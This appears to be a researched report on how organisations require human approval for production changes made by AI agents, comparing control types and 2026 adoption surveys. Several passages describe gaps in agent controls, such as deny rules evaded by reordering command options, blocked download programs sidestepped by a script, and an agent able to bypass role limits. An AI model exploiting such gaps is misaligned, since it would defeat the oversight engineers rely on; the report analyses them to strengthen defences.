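# Approval workflows for production changes made by AI agents: how far they are adopted and why

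## How an AI agent's change reaches a production system

An approval workflow for an AI agent is a procedure for deciding whether a change the agent has prepared may take effect on a live computer system. Organisations began to need such procedures when language models moved from answering questions to running commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a program that makes its own plans and pursues a person's goals by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The definition excludes programs that only complete the code a developer is typing. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and emphasises actions that affect real-world systems.

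The language model inside an agent only produces text. When that text names a tool and its inputs, such as a shell command or a file edit, the program around the model runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Because the program runs the tool in a separate step, an organisation can add a check before the tool runs.

A production system is a live system that users or a business depend on, rather than a copy for development or testing. Most IT departments use the definition of "change" from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Open Exam Prep's *6.4 Change Enablement* summarises the current edition's definition as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. This includes deploying new code, restarting a system or altering a single setting. An AI-initiated change is one that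 an agent proposes or carries out, whether or not a person asked for that particular change.

Suppose traffic to a web service has grown until the service uses all 100 connections its database permits, and new requests get errors. An agent reads the errors, counts the open connections and concludes that the limit should be 300. It may well be right. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to raise the limit if the database is otherwise working as expected. But the same errors also appear when queries lock tables and hold each other up, or when the application never closes its old connections, and then a higher limit may only postpone the next failure. AWS's *Why am I getting a "Too Many Connections" error* also warns that, in one version of the MySQL database with a built-in monitoring feature switched on, a higher limit takes up more memory, and in extreme cases a small machine runs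 out. Somebody therefore has reason to review this one-line change before it goes live, but users keep seeing errors during the review.

### Through the repository, or by direct command

The agent can make its change in the code repository, the shared store of a team's code and its full edit history. Many teams keep infrastructure settings there too. Working on a separate copy, the agent changes the setting from 100 to 300 in the relevant file and opens a merge request (called a pull request on GitHub), a proposal to add the edit to the main version. Automated tests and security scans run on the proposal. Once it meets the team's conditions, a person or a program merges it. Production changes only after that, when a deployment pipeline applies the new setting to the live database.

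Microsoft's engineers use this route for their own operations agent. In one case Microsoft describes, the agent traced a caching fault to a single earlier code change and submitted two fixes, one to the code and one to the alert that had gone off. One agent can also hand work to another. AWS, which sells a diagnostic agent, says an advertising team at Amazon has begun experimenting with other agents that take that agent's diagnosis, then propose and ship the fix.

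The other route is a direct command to the running system, which the agent issues using credentials for the database or the cloud account. It might restart a server, add two machines, raise a limit from 100 to 300, or write a row to the database. The command can take effect in seconds, and there is no proposal for anyone to read unless the organisation has built a step that creates one. A direct command can also leave the repository out of date. If the file there still holds the old limit, the next deployment may restore it without warning.

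*Agent Hooks* (Suri, 2026) describes a case close to the connection-limit one, in a Microsoft demonstration of its Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs cloud systems. An application had exhausted its connections to a PostgreSQL database, and P95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) had risen from about 120 milliseconds to 847. The agent found 83 active connections and restarted the database to clear stale ones, which brought latency back to about 120 milliseconds. The remedy was a restart rather than a higher limit, which shows how much depends on the diagnosis. However, Microsoft was demonstrating its own product and knew the correct remedy beforehand.

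### Four types of control

Under permission-only control, credentials and rules determine what the agent may do, and nobody approves individual changes. On the repository route, the agent can merge its own request once the tests pass, so the new limit goes live without anyone having read it. On the direct route, the limit becomes 300 at once if the agent's database account has the right to alter server settings. Otherwise, the database rejects the command and the agent can only report what it found. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a non-profit body on software security, recommends giving an agent the minimum permissions its task requires. The weakness is that permissions usually cover kinds of action, so they do not distinguish a sensible new limit from one that exhausts the machine's memory unless somebody has written the acceptable range into the rule.

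An approval gate holds a change until someone or something other than the agent that proposed it approves it. In the repository, the merge request stays open until a reviewer approves it. For direct commands, the program around the model must hold the command and show it to a reviewer. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the manual for the Azure agent, gives an example in which the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and presents Approve and Deny buttons. Only administrators of the agent can approve. In the connection-limit case, an engineer would see the proposed increase from 100 to 300 and could check how much memory the machine has before deciding. The service would keep failing in the meantime. In the manual, permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource at all, and the run mode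 separately determines whether it must ask first. The agent must satisfy both before it can act on Azure infrastructure.

A pre-approved change belongs to a type that somebody authorised in advance, so it runs without a new decision each time. An organisation might, for example, let an agent raise connection limits to at most 300 on machines above a certain size. A program then merges any request that changes only this value and stays within the range, or lets the equivalent direct command through. The database restart in Suri's demonstration was pre-approved in this way. Microsoft elsewhere describes the agent's Autonomous mode as one where "pre-approved sub-agents execute actions automatically". Pre-approval can look identical to permission-only control from the outside, because the command runs without a decision in both cases, but with pre-approval somebody has assessed the type of change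 and set its conditions. That assessment may not be thorough. Microsoft advises customers to start with approvals, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to autonomous operation wherever they find they are always approving. An unbroken run of approvals is some evidence that the agent's proposals are sound, but it could also mean that the approvers had stopped reading them.

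In after-the-fact review, a person or a program inspects the change once it has taken effect. For example, a colleague reads yesterday's merged requests and reverts the bad ones, or a monitoring program detects rising memory use after a connection limit is raised and triggers a rollback, a return to the state before the change. This works for changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new connection limit, but not for deleting a table that has no backup. OWASP accordingly lists logging and monitoring among the measures that limit damage without preventing it. The review also needs a record of what the agent did. Suri lists logging every agent action as a requirement, yet configures the audit log so that engineers have to switch it on for a particular conversation. If nobody remembers to, the log has no entries for that investigation.

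Most set-ups mix these controls. The same agent may read metrics freely, restart a server under a pre-approval, and wait for a person to approve any change to a database setting.

### Who approves, and whether the approval has force

A change can require approval from two people or from an automated reviewer. NIST's control *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* includes an option called dual authorisation, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. An automated reviewer is a second model or agent that examines what another agent proposes and approves it, blocks it or passes it on. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Human and automated review can also be combined. An automated reviewer could approve small increases in the connection limit and send larger ones to the engineer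 on call. An agent that only turns another agent's diagnosis into a fix, as in the Amazon experiment, is not a reviewer in this sense, because it continues the work and is not tasked with refusing it.

Whoever approves a change, the approval is binding only if the agent cannot make the change without it. An instruction in the prompt to ask first does not prevent the agent from going ahead. For example, a sample instruction file in GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* has a rule that agents should not modify the file that defines the deployment pipeline "without checking with the team". An agent may follow that rule nearly every time, but the rule cannot stop the edit when it doesn't. Anthropic states that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that written instructions influence what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Its page on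 instruction files calls them "context, not enforced configuration". A team that writes "ask before changing database settings" in the prompt, but gives the agent an account that can change them, still has permission-only control because the agent can make the change without approval.

Approval gates in software can still miss some of an agent's actions. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators can allow each tool, require approval for it or block it. GitLab enforces those settings in its chat and in code editors, but not for agent jobs on the machines that run automated pipelines. Microsoft's approval buttons cover operations on Azure infrastructure but not other actions, such as sending emails. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule refusing commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same command with an option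 placed before "push".

Suri's safety check has two such problems. First, Suri describes it as one of the checks that run after the agent has executed a tool, but says in the same post that it blocks dangerous commands. A check that ran after execution could report that a database had been deleted but could not prevent the deletion. Second, the published script lists permitted and forbidden commands, but its last line allows any command on neither list. A command to raise the connection limit is on neither list, so the script would allow it, even though Suri describes a set-up in which only pre-approved operations can execute.

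OWASP recommends that the system receiving a command check whether it is authorised, rather than leaving that decision to the model. For the connection limit, this means the agent's account cannot change database settings. A separate deployment account makes the change, and only from a merge request with a recorded approval.

### How organisations approved changes before agents

Most current rules for agents adapt older rules for people. In peer review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the main version. A change advisory board is more formal, with members from outside the team who examine proposed changes and approve or reject them. Both can satisfy separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not also authorise it. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, says the rule is meant to ensure that no individual controls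 a process from end to end, and that regulators commonly require it.

ITIL sorts changes by how much fresh judgement they need. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* describes three types. Standard changes are low-risk, routine and authorised in advance. Normal changes are assessed in proportion to their risk. Emergency changes must be made as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident. Atlassian, which makes software for IT teams, explains that a standard change, such as adding memory or storage, skips approval because the procedure has already been approved once. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* lets staff document emergency changes afterwards.

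The controls on agents closely follow the division into standard, normal and emergency changes. A pre-approved agent action is a standard change, and an approval gate handles normal changes. After-the-fact review lets agents make everyday changes before anyone reviews them, which people could do mainly in emergencies. Raising the connection limit could be any of the three types. It is a standard change if the organisation has done it many times before, a normal change if it has not, and an emergency change if the service is already down.

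Research on the older practice also suggests which kinds of approval help. DORA's 2019 research found that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA recommends peer review backed by automated tests. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to an advisory board did not correlate with better availability, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with it. These findings are correlations, and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to keep boards. The findings also come from processes designed for changes made by people. A colleague who proposes a change can usually explain it and bears some responsibility for it, but an agent does not do either in the same way.

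Separation of duties becomes harder to apply for a related reason. If a developer tells an agent to fix the connection errors and then approves the agent's merge request, the record shows two accounts, but perhaps only one person exercised any judgement. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends linking each agent's identity to the person who requested the action, which at least makes such cases visible.

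### What "adopted" can mean

An organisation can say truthfully that it has adopted human approval for agents' changes and mean any of three things.

An organisation may have a written policy that a person must approve every database change an agent makes, but the agent's account may still be able to make the change without that approval. NIST's rule on access for changes, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, requires organisations to "define, document, approve, and enforce" their restrictions, but an organisation can do the first three without enforcing the restrictions.

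An approval workflow may have a technically enforced gate. For example, if an agent tries to change a limit of 100, the limit stays at 100 until somebody presses Approve. An outsider can verify that the gate is enforced by inspecting the configuration or having the agent attempt the change without approval.

Or it may have a gate at which the reviewer examines the change, which here would mean looking at the machine's memory and asking why the connections ran out. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry in the log. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work, and one shortcut they documented was treating test results as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. Tests are a poor guide to a connection limit because a test environment seldom carries production traffic, so a bad value can pass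 as easily as a good one. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. But the researchers chose experienced, heavy users in well-resourced organisations, so reviewers elsewhere are probably not more thorough in general.

As indirect measures, GitLab suggests counting how often an approval gate pauses an agent's action and how often the action is then blocked or modified. If a gate has never blocked an action, the agent may be very reliable, or nobody may be reading the requests. A survey question such as "do you require human approval?" is less informative, because respondents can answer yes whether they have an attentive reviewer or only a policy document.

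## How many organisations require approval

In surveys from 2026, the share of organisations that require a person to approve what their AI agents do ranges from a quarter to more than three quarters. None of the large surveys asked specifically about changes to production systems. They asked about "high-risk" actions, decisions, "each step" or sensitive work. Sponsors tend to publish the answers without the questions, so readers usually have to infer what was asked from the sponsor's description of the result. Most of the sponsors sell software or advice for governing agents.

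### A reported fall from 40% to 25%

The lowest figure is in JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?* (July 2026), where a quarter of organisations required human review before an agent took a high-risk action. Another 44% used automated review afterwards, and 26% let agents take such actions without human review. Six months earlier, according to the company, 40% had required review beforehand and 11% had allowed full autonomy. JumpCloud, which sells software that controls what people and AI agents may access, surveyed 800 IT leaders at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom.

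Most organisations cannot have abandoned a review requirement if only 40% had one before. Even at face value, the numbers therefore do not support the headline of JumpCloud's press release, *New Study* (2026), which said that most organisations "have abandoned" human oversight.

A larger problem with the trend is that the company changed the question wording, the response options and the make-up of the sample between surveys. In a note at the end of the July report, it advises readers to treat the trends as "directional" for this reason. The press release leaves out this warning, and so does *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a post on the company's blog.

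The earlier survey appears to be the one behind JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), published in April, which covered 261 IT, security and identity decision-makers. That report also puts full autonomy at 11%, and two of its other figures match baselines in the July report. JumpCloud had also surveyed 825 IT leaders in September 2025 for *When It Comes To AI, Are You Ready?* (2026), but the matching figures suggest that the baselines came from the smaller survey. The April report has no overall figure for approval. It gives 48% for organisations still testing agents, 42% for those using them in low-risk work and 29% for those using them in business-critical work. The average, weighted by group size, is about 40%.

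Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 15-point fall between samples of 261 and 800. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 22 points. The changes in method could produce it, however, and the published numbers contain several signs that they mattered:

- In the April report, prior approval, post-action review and full autonomy add up to about 86%, which leaves 14% for some other answer. In July they add up to 95%. An answer that about one respondent in seven chose the first time was either missing or much less popular the second time.
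- The April report also compares countries, and there 52% of American and 64% of British organisations use human-in-the-loop approvals, meaning that a person has to approve before the agent proceeds. No mix of 52% and 64% averages 40%. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the same survey contained two measures of approval at least 12 points apart.
- The July survey covered only organisations whose main office software is Google Workspace. JumpCloud reports that organisations using nothing but Workspace plan to expand AI faster than those that combine it with Microsoft 365, and that the organisations it rates as most advanced allow full autonomy more often than the least advanced (35% against 21%). A sample without Microsoft-only organisations may therefore lean towards autonomy.
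- In April 72% of respondents had agents in production. In July it was "more than six in ten", although the company describes agents as moving deeper into production.

The figures for after-the-fact review have a similar problem. In April the company described 35% of organisations as "automated with post-action review", which could mean that a person reviews the agent's automated actions. By July the category was "automated review after the fact", in which a program does the reviewing.

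The split between testing and business-critical work, where approval was rarest, may be more informative than the trend. JumpCloud writes that oversight is "declining precisely where the stakes are highest", but it compared different organisations at one moment rather than following them from testing into production. Organisations that put agents into critical work may have trusted them more from the start. With only about 73 and 81 respondents in the two groups, the true gap could also be anywhere from about 4 to 34 points.

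### Surveys in which most organisations require approval

At the other end, Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues report in *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* that 70% of chief information officers require human approval "at each step". The article comes from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which surveyed 130 chief information and chief technology officers in 2026. The article does not define a step, which could be a single command or a stage of a longer workflow. If it is a single command, an agent investigating database connection errors would need approval for each query it ran. That would be very slow, so many respondents probably meant something looser.

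In the same survey, only 10% could describe, when asked, the core governance information for every agent in production. Another 60% said they were adding governance to an already sizeable portfolio of agents. An officer who cannot describe every production agent cannot easily know whether each one waits for approval, so the officers' answers about approval are better evidence of what they have asked for than of what the agents do.

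Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) reports an almost identical figure, 69%, but defines it in two ways. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, commissioned the research firm Y2 to survey 919 senior leaders in November and December 2025, all involved in agent projects at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The report states in large type that humans currently verify 69% of agents' *decisions*, but the text on the same page states that "more than two-thirds" of *respondents* work at organisations where humans validate such decisions.

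These quantities can differ widely. If 69% of organisations verified one decision in ten and the rest verified none, the statement about respondents would be true, but people would be checking only about 7% of decisions. Neither meaning fits well with the finding that only 47% of respondents named human review of outputs as a way they validate agents. If the other 53% do no human review, people verify at most 47% of decisions on average, counting each organisation equally. Respondents probably understood "verified" loosely, perhaps counting a glance at a monitoring dashboard. Verification can also happen after a decision has taken effect, so the 69% does not measure approval gates under either meaning.

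The highest figure comes from *Bounded Autonomy*, a study by G2, which runs a software review website. G2 used AI to classify the transcripts of 303 interviews with business professionals, each lasting 4 to 32 minutes. In sensitive or regulated work, 77% said that AI could assist but that a person had to approve, and another 17% allowed no autonomy at all. G2 lists production changes, commitments and negotiations among the things its interviewees would not leave to AI, which makes this the large study closest to the subject. For work in general, however, 54% had people review only the exceptions, and 39% had them review every output or workflow step.

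The G2 figures are not entirely consistent, though. The share reviewing every output or step is 39% in one passage and 43% in another. G2 tells software vendors that 42% of organisations let agents run core workflows unsupervised, but in the main text 42% is the share who think autonomous agents are still years away from core workflows. The 77% figure also mixes what interviewees do with what they think should happen.

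### One set of answers, several possible headlines

Zapier, which sells software for automating work across applications, surveyed 518 US directors, vice presidents and senior executives about human approval of AI actions (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*). The survey firm Centiment questioned them between 1 and 7 July 2026. All worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. Of the respondents, 26% said people approved every AI-powered action that was feasible to review by hand, 29% said people approved most actions, 30% said people stepped in only for high-stakes actions, and 15% said the AI ran without human approval.

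The 45% in the title is the sum of the last two groups. Gillespie also adds up the first three and reports that 85% of companies have some human approval or oversight. Counting only the first group gives a lower figure that is also correct, with a quarter of companies requiring approval for everything.

Zapier's results are hard to reconcile with JumpCloud's July figures. Counting companies that step in only for high-stakes actions, up to 85% of those in Zapier's survey have a person involved in such actions, but only 25% of JumpCloud's respondents require human review before high-risk actions. Part of the gap is probably because Zapier's results cover only companies with a written policy. Its respondents were also answering about all kinds of AI-powered work, and "stepping in" does not have to happen before the action.

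The largest survey, published by Deloitte in January 2026, covered 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries. It found that 21% had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte defines governance as real-time monitoring, audit trails and clear limits on which decisions need human approval. An organisation could require approval for every change and still lack monitoring or audit trails, so the 21% figure doesn't measure how many organisations require approval.

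### Answers from staff in one software company

All of these surveys rely heavily on managers and executives. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) gives a small indication of how people closer to the work would answer. The case study analyses 98 interviews across eleven teams in one software company, all conducted by one member of staff between July and September 2026. One of the questionnaires included a question about whether AI executes actions and under what control, which ten people answered. Three said AI executes actions with approval, one said it does so unsupervised, two said it does not execute actions, and four were unsure.

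Ten people at one company, chosen because they were available, cannot show how common approval gates are elsewhere. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. "Unsure" was the most common answer, which is more interesting because a typical industry survey has one respondent per organisation, often a senior one, who gives a definite answer on behalf of colleagues who may be just as unsure.

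On another team, which answered a different questionnaire, 32 of 33 people said their agents could do at least one of editing files, running commands or opening changes for review. The questionnaire had no question about whether anybody had to approve these actions, so Verì rightly does not combine the two results. Across the other ten teams, 59 of 65 respondents either did not know of any AI policy or were unclear about its details. The company may still have had a policy, so an executive and an engineer at the same company could give very different answers about whether agents need approval.

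### The figures side by side

| Source | Who answered | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpCloud, April 2026 | 261 IT, security and identity decision-makers, US and UK | Organisations requiring human approval before high-risk actions | About 40% (calculated from three groups); 11% full autonomy |
| JumpCloud, July 2026 | 800 IT leaders, US and UK, Google Workspace users | Organisations requiring human review before high-risk actions | 25%; 44% automated review afterwards; 26% full autonomy |
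| Boileau and colleagues, 2026 | 130 chief information and technology officers | Officers requiring human approval at each step | 70% |
| Dynatrace, November–December 2025 | 919 senior leaders, 15 countries | Decisions a human verifies, or respondents whose organisations verify them | 69% |
| Gillespie, July 2026 | 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy | Companies where people approve AI-powered actions | 26% every feasible action; 29% most; 30% high-stakes only; 15% none |
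| G2 | 303 business professionals, in interviews | Interviewees who say sensitive work needs human approval | 77% |
| Deloitte, January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders, 24 countries | Organisations with mature governance of agents | 21% |
| Verì, July–September 2026 | 10 staff at one software company | Staff who call agent execution approval-gated | 3 of 10 |

### Why the figures differ so much

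Sampling error explains very little of the spread. For 70% of 130 respondents, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 130), or about 8 points, which gives a range of roughly 62% to 78%. For 25% of 800, the range is 22% to 28%. The two ranges are still 34 points apart. The formula assumes that respondents are drawn at random from all organisations, but a survey of Google Workspace users or of companies with a written AI policy doesn't meet that assumption, and a larger sample would not correct the problem.

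The results depend much more on what each survey counts, so the same controls can be classified differently. Suppose that each month a company's agent restarts servers 95 times under a pre-approval and makes 5 database changes, each of which a person must approve first. The company requires approval for high-risk actions, so it would count towards the 25% in JumpCloud's July survey. It does not require approval at each step, so it would fall outside the 70% that Boileau and colleagues report. If the Dynatrace figure is a share of decisions, this company's share would be 5%. In Zapier's survey, it would belong with the 30% who step in only when the stakes are high.

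Counting agents instead of organisations makes little difference, at least in JumpCloud's April data. Organisations with agents in business-critical work had an average of 20.3 agents, and those still testing had 10.8. If each group's approval rate applies to all of its agents, about 38% of agents needed approval for high-risk actions, while about 40% of organisations required it. Counting decisions could change the result far more, because one agent can act thousands of times before another gets its first approval.

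Similar results can also look contradictory when surveys use different denominators. In the April survey, 24% of organisations with business-critical deployments let agents take high-risk actions with no human oversight. Those organisations make up 31% of the sample, so the figure is about 7% of all respondents. HFS Research, an analyst firm, reports that 7% of enterprises run AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. The exact match is probably luck, since the questions differ, but the two findings are much closer than 24% and 7% suggest.

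Sponsors also define risk fairly loosely. Krishna describes high-risk actions as those inside critical databases, production environments and communication platforms. The same company's April report gives financial transactions, identity changes and access provisioning as examples. A respondent whose agents restart servers but never touch payments could reasonably answer either way. Many organisations also have no single rule, so their respondents have to reduce several policies to one answer. In Zapier's survey, 62% varied their approval policy by department or function, and 52% based approval on whether an action could be undone.

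Some respondents may also be reporting a written policy that no approval gate enforces, and some organisations may not have settled on a policy. In Dynatrace's survey, the most commonly named technical barrier was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent may act alone and when it needs human approval.

Some of the figures are probably inflated because the respondents were senior. In JumpCloud's survey, 68% of chief information officers said agents were fully integrated into formal access policies, compared with 35% of IT managers and team leads. The sample of 261 must have included few chief information officers, and the question was not about approval. But if a similar gap exists for approval, a survey of only chief information and technology officers will overstate how many organisations require it. Operations engineers would be better placed to answer because they see whether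 the agent actually stops for approval. Dynatrace's survey included some people responsible for site reliability (keeping live systems running) but did not report their answers separately.

The survey results are more consistent at the extremes. Only a minority of organisations in each survey let agents act with no human oversight, at 11% and 26% in the two JumpCloud surveys and 15% in Zapier's. It seems that only a minority approve everything, at 26% in Zapier's survey and 39% in G2's, with Oliver Wyman's 70% as the exception. Most organisations are probably somewhere in between, with people approving some of what agents do and checking the rest later, if at all. The share that enforce approval before changes to production systems could be almost anywhere within that middle range.

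### Whether approval is becoming less common

The best available check on the reported fall is a quarterly survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG of US leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. In one of the survey's recurring answers, a person validates an agent's outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. The share choosing this answer rose from 25% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025). It was 57% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) and 52% in the *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026).

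Human validation therefore became much more common among these companies during 2025 and then roughly levelled off. The latest wave had 204 respondents, and a 5-point drop is well within sampling error for samples of that size. Earlier waves were smaller, with 130 respondents in the third quarter of 2025 according to CIO Dive. The level is also uncertain, because KPMG elsewhere reports that 63% required human validation of outputs in the first quarter of 2026.

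This may be consistent with the fall that JumpCloud reports. An organisation that switches from approving each action to checking the results would raise KPMG's figure and lower JumpCloud's. KPMG also asks how leaders intend to manage agent risk over the next 6 to 12 months, not what they do today, and the companies it surveys are generally much larger than JumpCloud's. Mid-sized organisations may have dropped approvals while large ones kept them.

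Other KPMG survey answers come closer to prior approval. The share of leaders who were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human-in-the-loop oversight rose from 45% to 61% between the second and third quarters of 2025, but KPMG's summaries of the next three quarters do not repeat that wording. In the third quarter, 63% barred agents from accessing sensitive data without human oversight. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026) puts that figure at 60% for the fourth quarter. KPMG also reports that nearly half of organisations used human-in-the-loop controls across high-risk workflows that quarter, which is reasonably close to JumpCloud's baseline of 40%, also from late 2025.

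The later KPMG waves show no sign that approval has since fallen sharply everywhere. In September 2026 KPMG reported that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide autonomously. The first-quarter figure was 44%, although KPMG worded that result so that it also covered buying agents from trusted providers. With samples like these, a 5-point increase is not evidence of a real rise.

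No independent survey covered here confirms the fall from 40% to 25%, and the one that comes closest to testing it suggests stability among large companies. The July survey is still decent evidence that a sizeable minority of mid-sized organisations let agents take high-risk actions without human review. To show that this minority has grown, researchers would need to ask comparable samples the same question at least twice, preferably sampling the engineers who run the systems.

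## Limiting what an agent can do without reviewing each change

Permission-only control, in which nobody approves individual changes, usually combines several restrictions, and each catches a different kind of mistake.

### Identity and credentials

A database or cloud service checks which account is making a request and allows any action that account has rights to. If an agent has its own account, administrators can give it fewer rights than the engineer who started it, and the log shows which actions were the agent's. An agent that uses the engineer's account can do anything the engineer can, whether or not the task requires it.

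GitLab recommends granting an agent access to a resource only if both the agent and the person who instructed it are authorized to use it. This prevents a junior developer from using an agent with broader permissions to reach resources they couldn't reach alone.

The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or token. A narrow credential covers only certain resources and operations, and a short-lived one stops working after minutes or hours. The service checks both limits when a request arrives. A short lifetime mostly helps when somebody steals a credential or forgets to cancel it. It does little against a mistake, because an agent can delete a database before even a ten-minute credential expires.

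It is often hard to know in advance how narrow a credential can be. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test for the permissions that a repository's rules request for a coding agent. The test compares a run with all the permissions against a run with one removed. If the agent still completes the task, that permission was probably unnecessary. Another task might still need it, though, and the test can't show that a necessary permission is safe.

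### Read-only access, sandboxes and restricted interfaces

With read-only access, an agent can view metrics, logs and settings, but the system rejects any attempt to change them. This does not stop the agent from receiving confidential data or giving bad advice. For example, an engineer might follow its mistaken recommendation of 300 connections.

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running commands. The agent can do almost anything inside it, but the operating system or virtual machine checks each attempt to reach a file or network address outside. This protects the live system until somebody moves the result out of the sandbox, when another control has to take over.

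Products differ in how much isolation they provide. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has no operating-system-level isolation. The word "sandbox" in its code refers to separate working copies of a repository. By default, OpenCode allows any action inside the project folder and asks the user only in a few cases, such as when the agent wants to reach files elsewhere, read a file that typically holds passwords, or seems stuck in a loop. OpenAI's Codex and a second version of OpenCode's permission system do the opposite and deny actions unless a rule allows them. Two teams using OpenCode may therefore have quite different protection.

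The settings in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) are an example of such a configuration. They let Claude Code run any shell command and edit almost any file without asking, but forbid web searches, three named download programs and the reading of stored keys. They also switch on a sandbox and automatically approve commands that run inside it. The stated aim is to block all web access, but forbidding three programs cannot do that alone, because a Python script can download a page without them. Only the sandbox's own network restrictions would stop such a script. These settings were for a research project, but a team could easily write a similar file for an agent that works on live systems.

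An intermediary interface is a program between the agent and the system. It gives the agent a fixed list of operations, which might let it raise a database's connection limit but not send the database arbitrary commands. The interface checks that each requested operation is on the list and that its inputs have the right form. If both checks pass, it carries out the operation without evaluating the agent's reason for requesting it.

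One such interface is GitLab's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It lets outside agents read issues and merge requests and perform certain GitLab operations. Some products also hide forbidden tools from the agent, as GitLab does when an administrator sets a tool to "Always Deny". Hiding a tool reduces pointless attempts to use it, but the agent may still be able to get the same result with another tool, such as a general command line.

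### Policy rules and limits on steps or spending

Policy rules check the change itself. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project for running cloud software, gives the example of a rule that blocks public storage. A deployment pipeline can apply such a rule before it deploys a change, and a cloud platform can apply it when it receives a direct command. A list of permitted changes is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks harmful changes that nobody anticipated, but somebody has to extend it whenever the agent's job grows.

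Like an approval requirement, a policy rule binds an agent only if it runs outside the agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word file of written rules with a gate in front of a mock service. The gate, not the file, blocked and logged forbidden requests.

Finally, the program around the model can stop the agent once it reaches a maximum number of steps, model calls or amount of money spent. Futurum Group's *GitLab's Salvo in the Agent Control Plane Race* describes credits that GitLab customers can use to track and limit agents' usage. Such limits help when an agent keeps repeating a failing action, but they do almost nothing to prevent damage from a single bad command, since deleting a database may take only one step. A limit can also stop an agent halfway through a repair, for example after it has taken a server out of service but before it has put the server back.

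### How teams restrict agents already in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these restrictions. Its data come from 20 case studies and an online survey, conducted between April and November 2025. The case studies covered 14 systems in full production and six pilots, and each involved interviewing engineers for 30 to 90 minutes. The survey received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The study counts any agent with real users as "in production", which would include an insurance claims assistant that cannot alter a server, so it is not specifically about changes to production systems.

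In the best-known result, 68% of deployed agents execute at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% at most four. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68% is uncertain by about 12 points either way from sampling error alone. Step counts were higher when the researchers included prototypes and research systems, which supports their view that teams deliberately limit autonomy as they move towards deployment.

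However, an agent can stop for human input without asking anyone to approve a change. The 68% comes from a question about how many steps can run "until user input is required", and the questionnaire defined "user" broadly enough to include other software. A support agent that searches three documents, answers a question and waits for the next one needs input after four steps, but it has not asked for approval. An agent that restarts a server and then asks whether the user wants anything else also stops for input without having asked for approval. Conversely, an agent that runs hundreds of read-only queries before requesting approval for its only change would fall outside the 68%, although it has a strict approval gate. The survey had a separate question about whether users act as approvers.

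Some agents may also stop early because their tasks are short. Respondents could attribute the number of steps to how complex the problem was or how unpredictably the agent planned, as well as to preset limits.

The study also found that 74% of 31 respondents relied on people to evaluate the agent's output, but those people did not necessarily approve each change. The question was about what gave respondents confidence in the system's quality, and the options included expert review and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. A team could do both before launch and then let the agent make changes without approval.

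The interviews are more informative about permissions. Six teams restricted their agents to read-only operations. One of these agents diagnoses incidents, writes bug reports and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. In another case, engineers carry out an operations agent's recommendations. Formally, permissions are the only control here, but a person decides on every change because only a person can make it.

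Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. In one of them, a code migration agent tests its changes in a copy of the live environment, then software verifies the code and makes the final decision on whether to merge it. Another team wrote its own interface around its production tools and hid the internal details from the agent. One more team gave its agent the same role as the user, but reported that the agent can bypass this restriction when tools or documents have conflicting permissions.

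These approaches cover at most 11 of the 20 teams. The interviewees generally prioritized the quality of the agent's output and expected security to follow from the restricted design. Some systems that serve outside customers did require human approval at critical steps.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through professional networks and events, and most of the case-study teams were in the Americas. They present their findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

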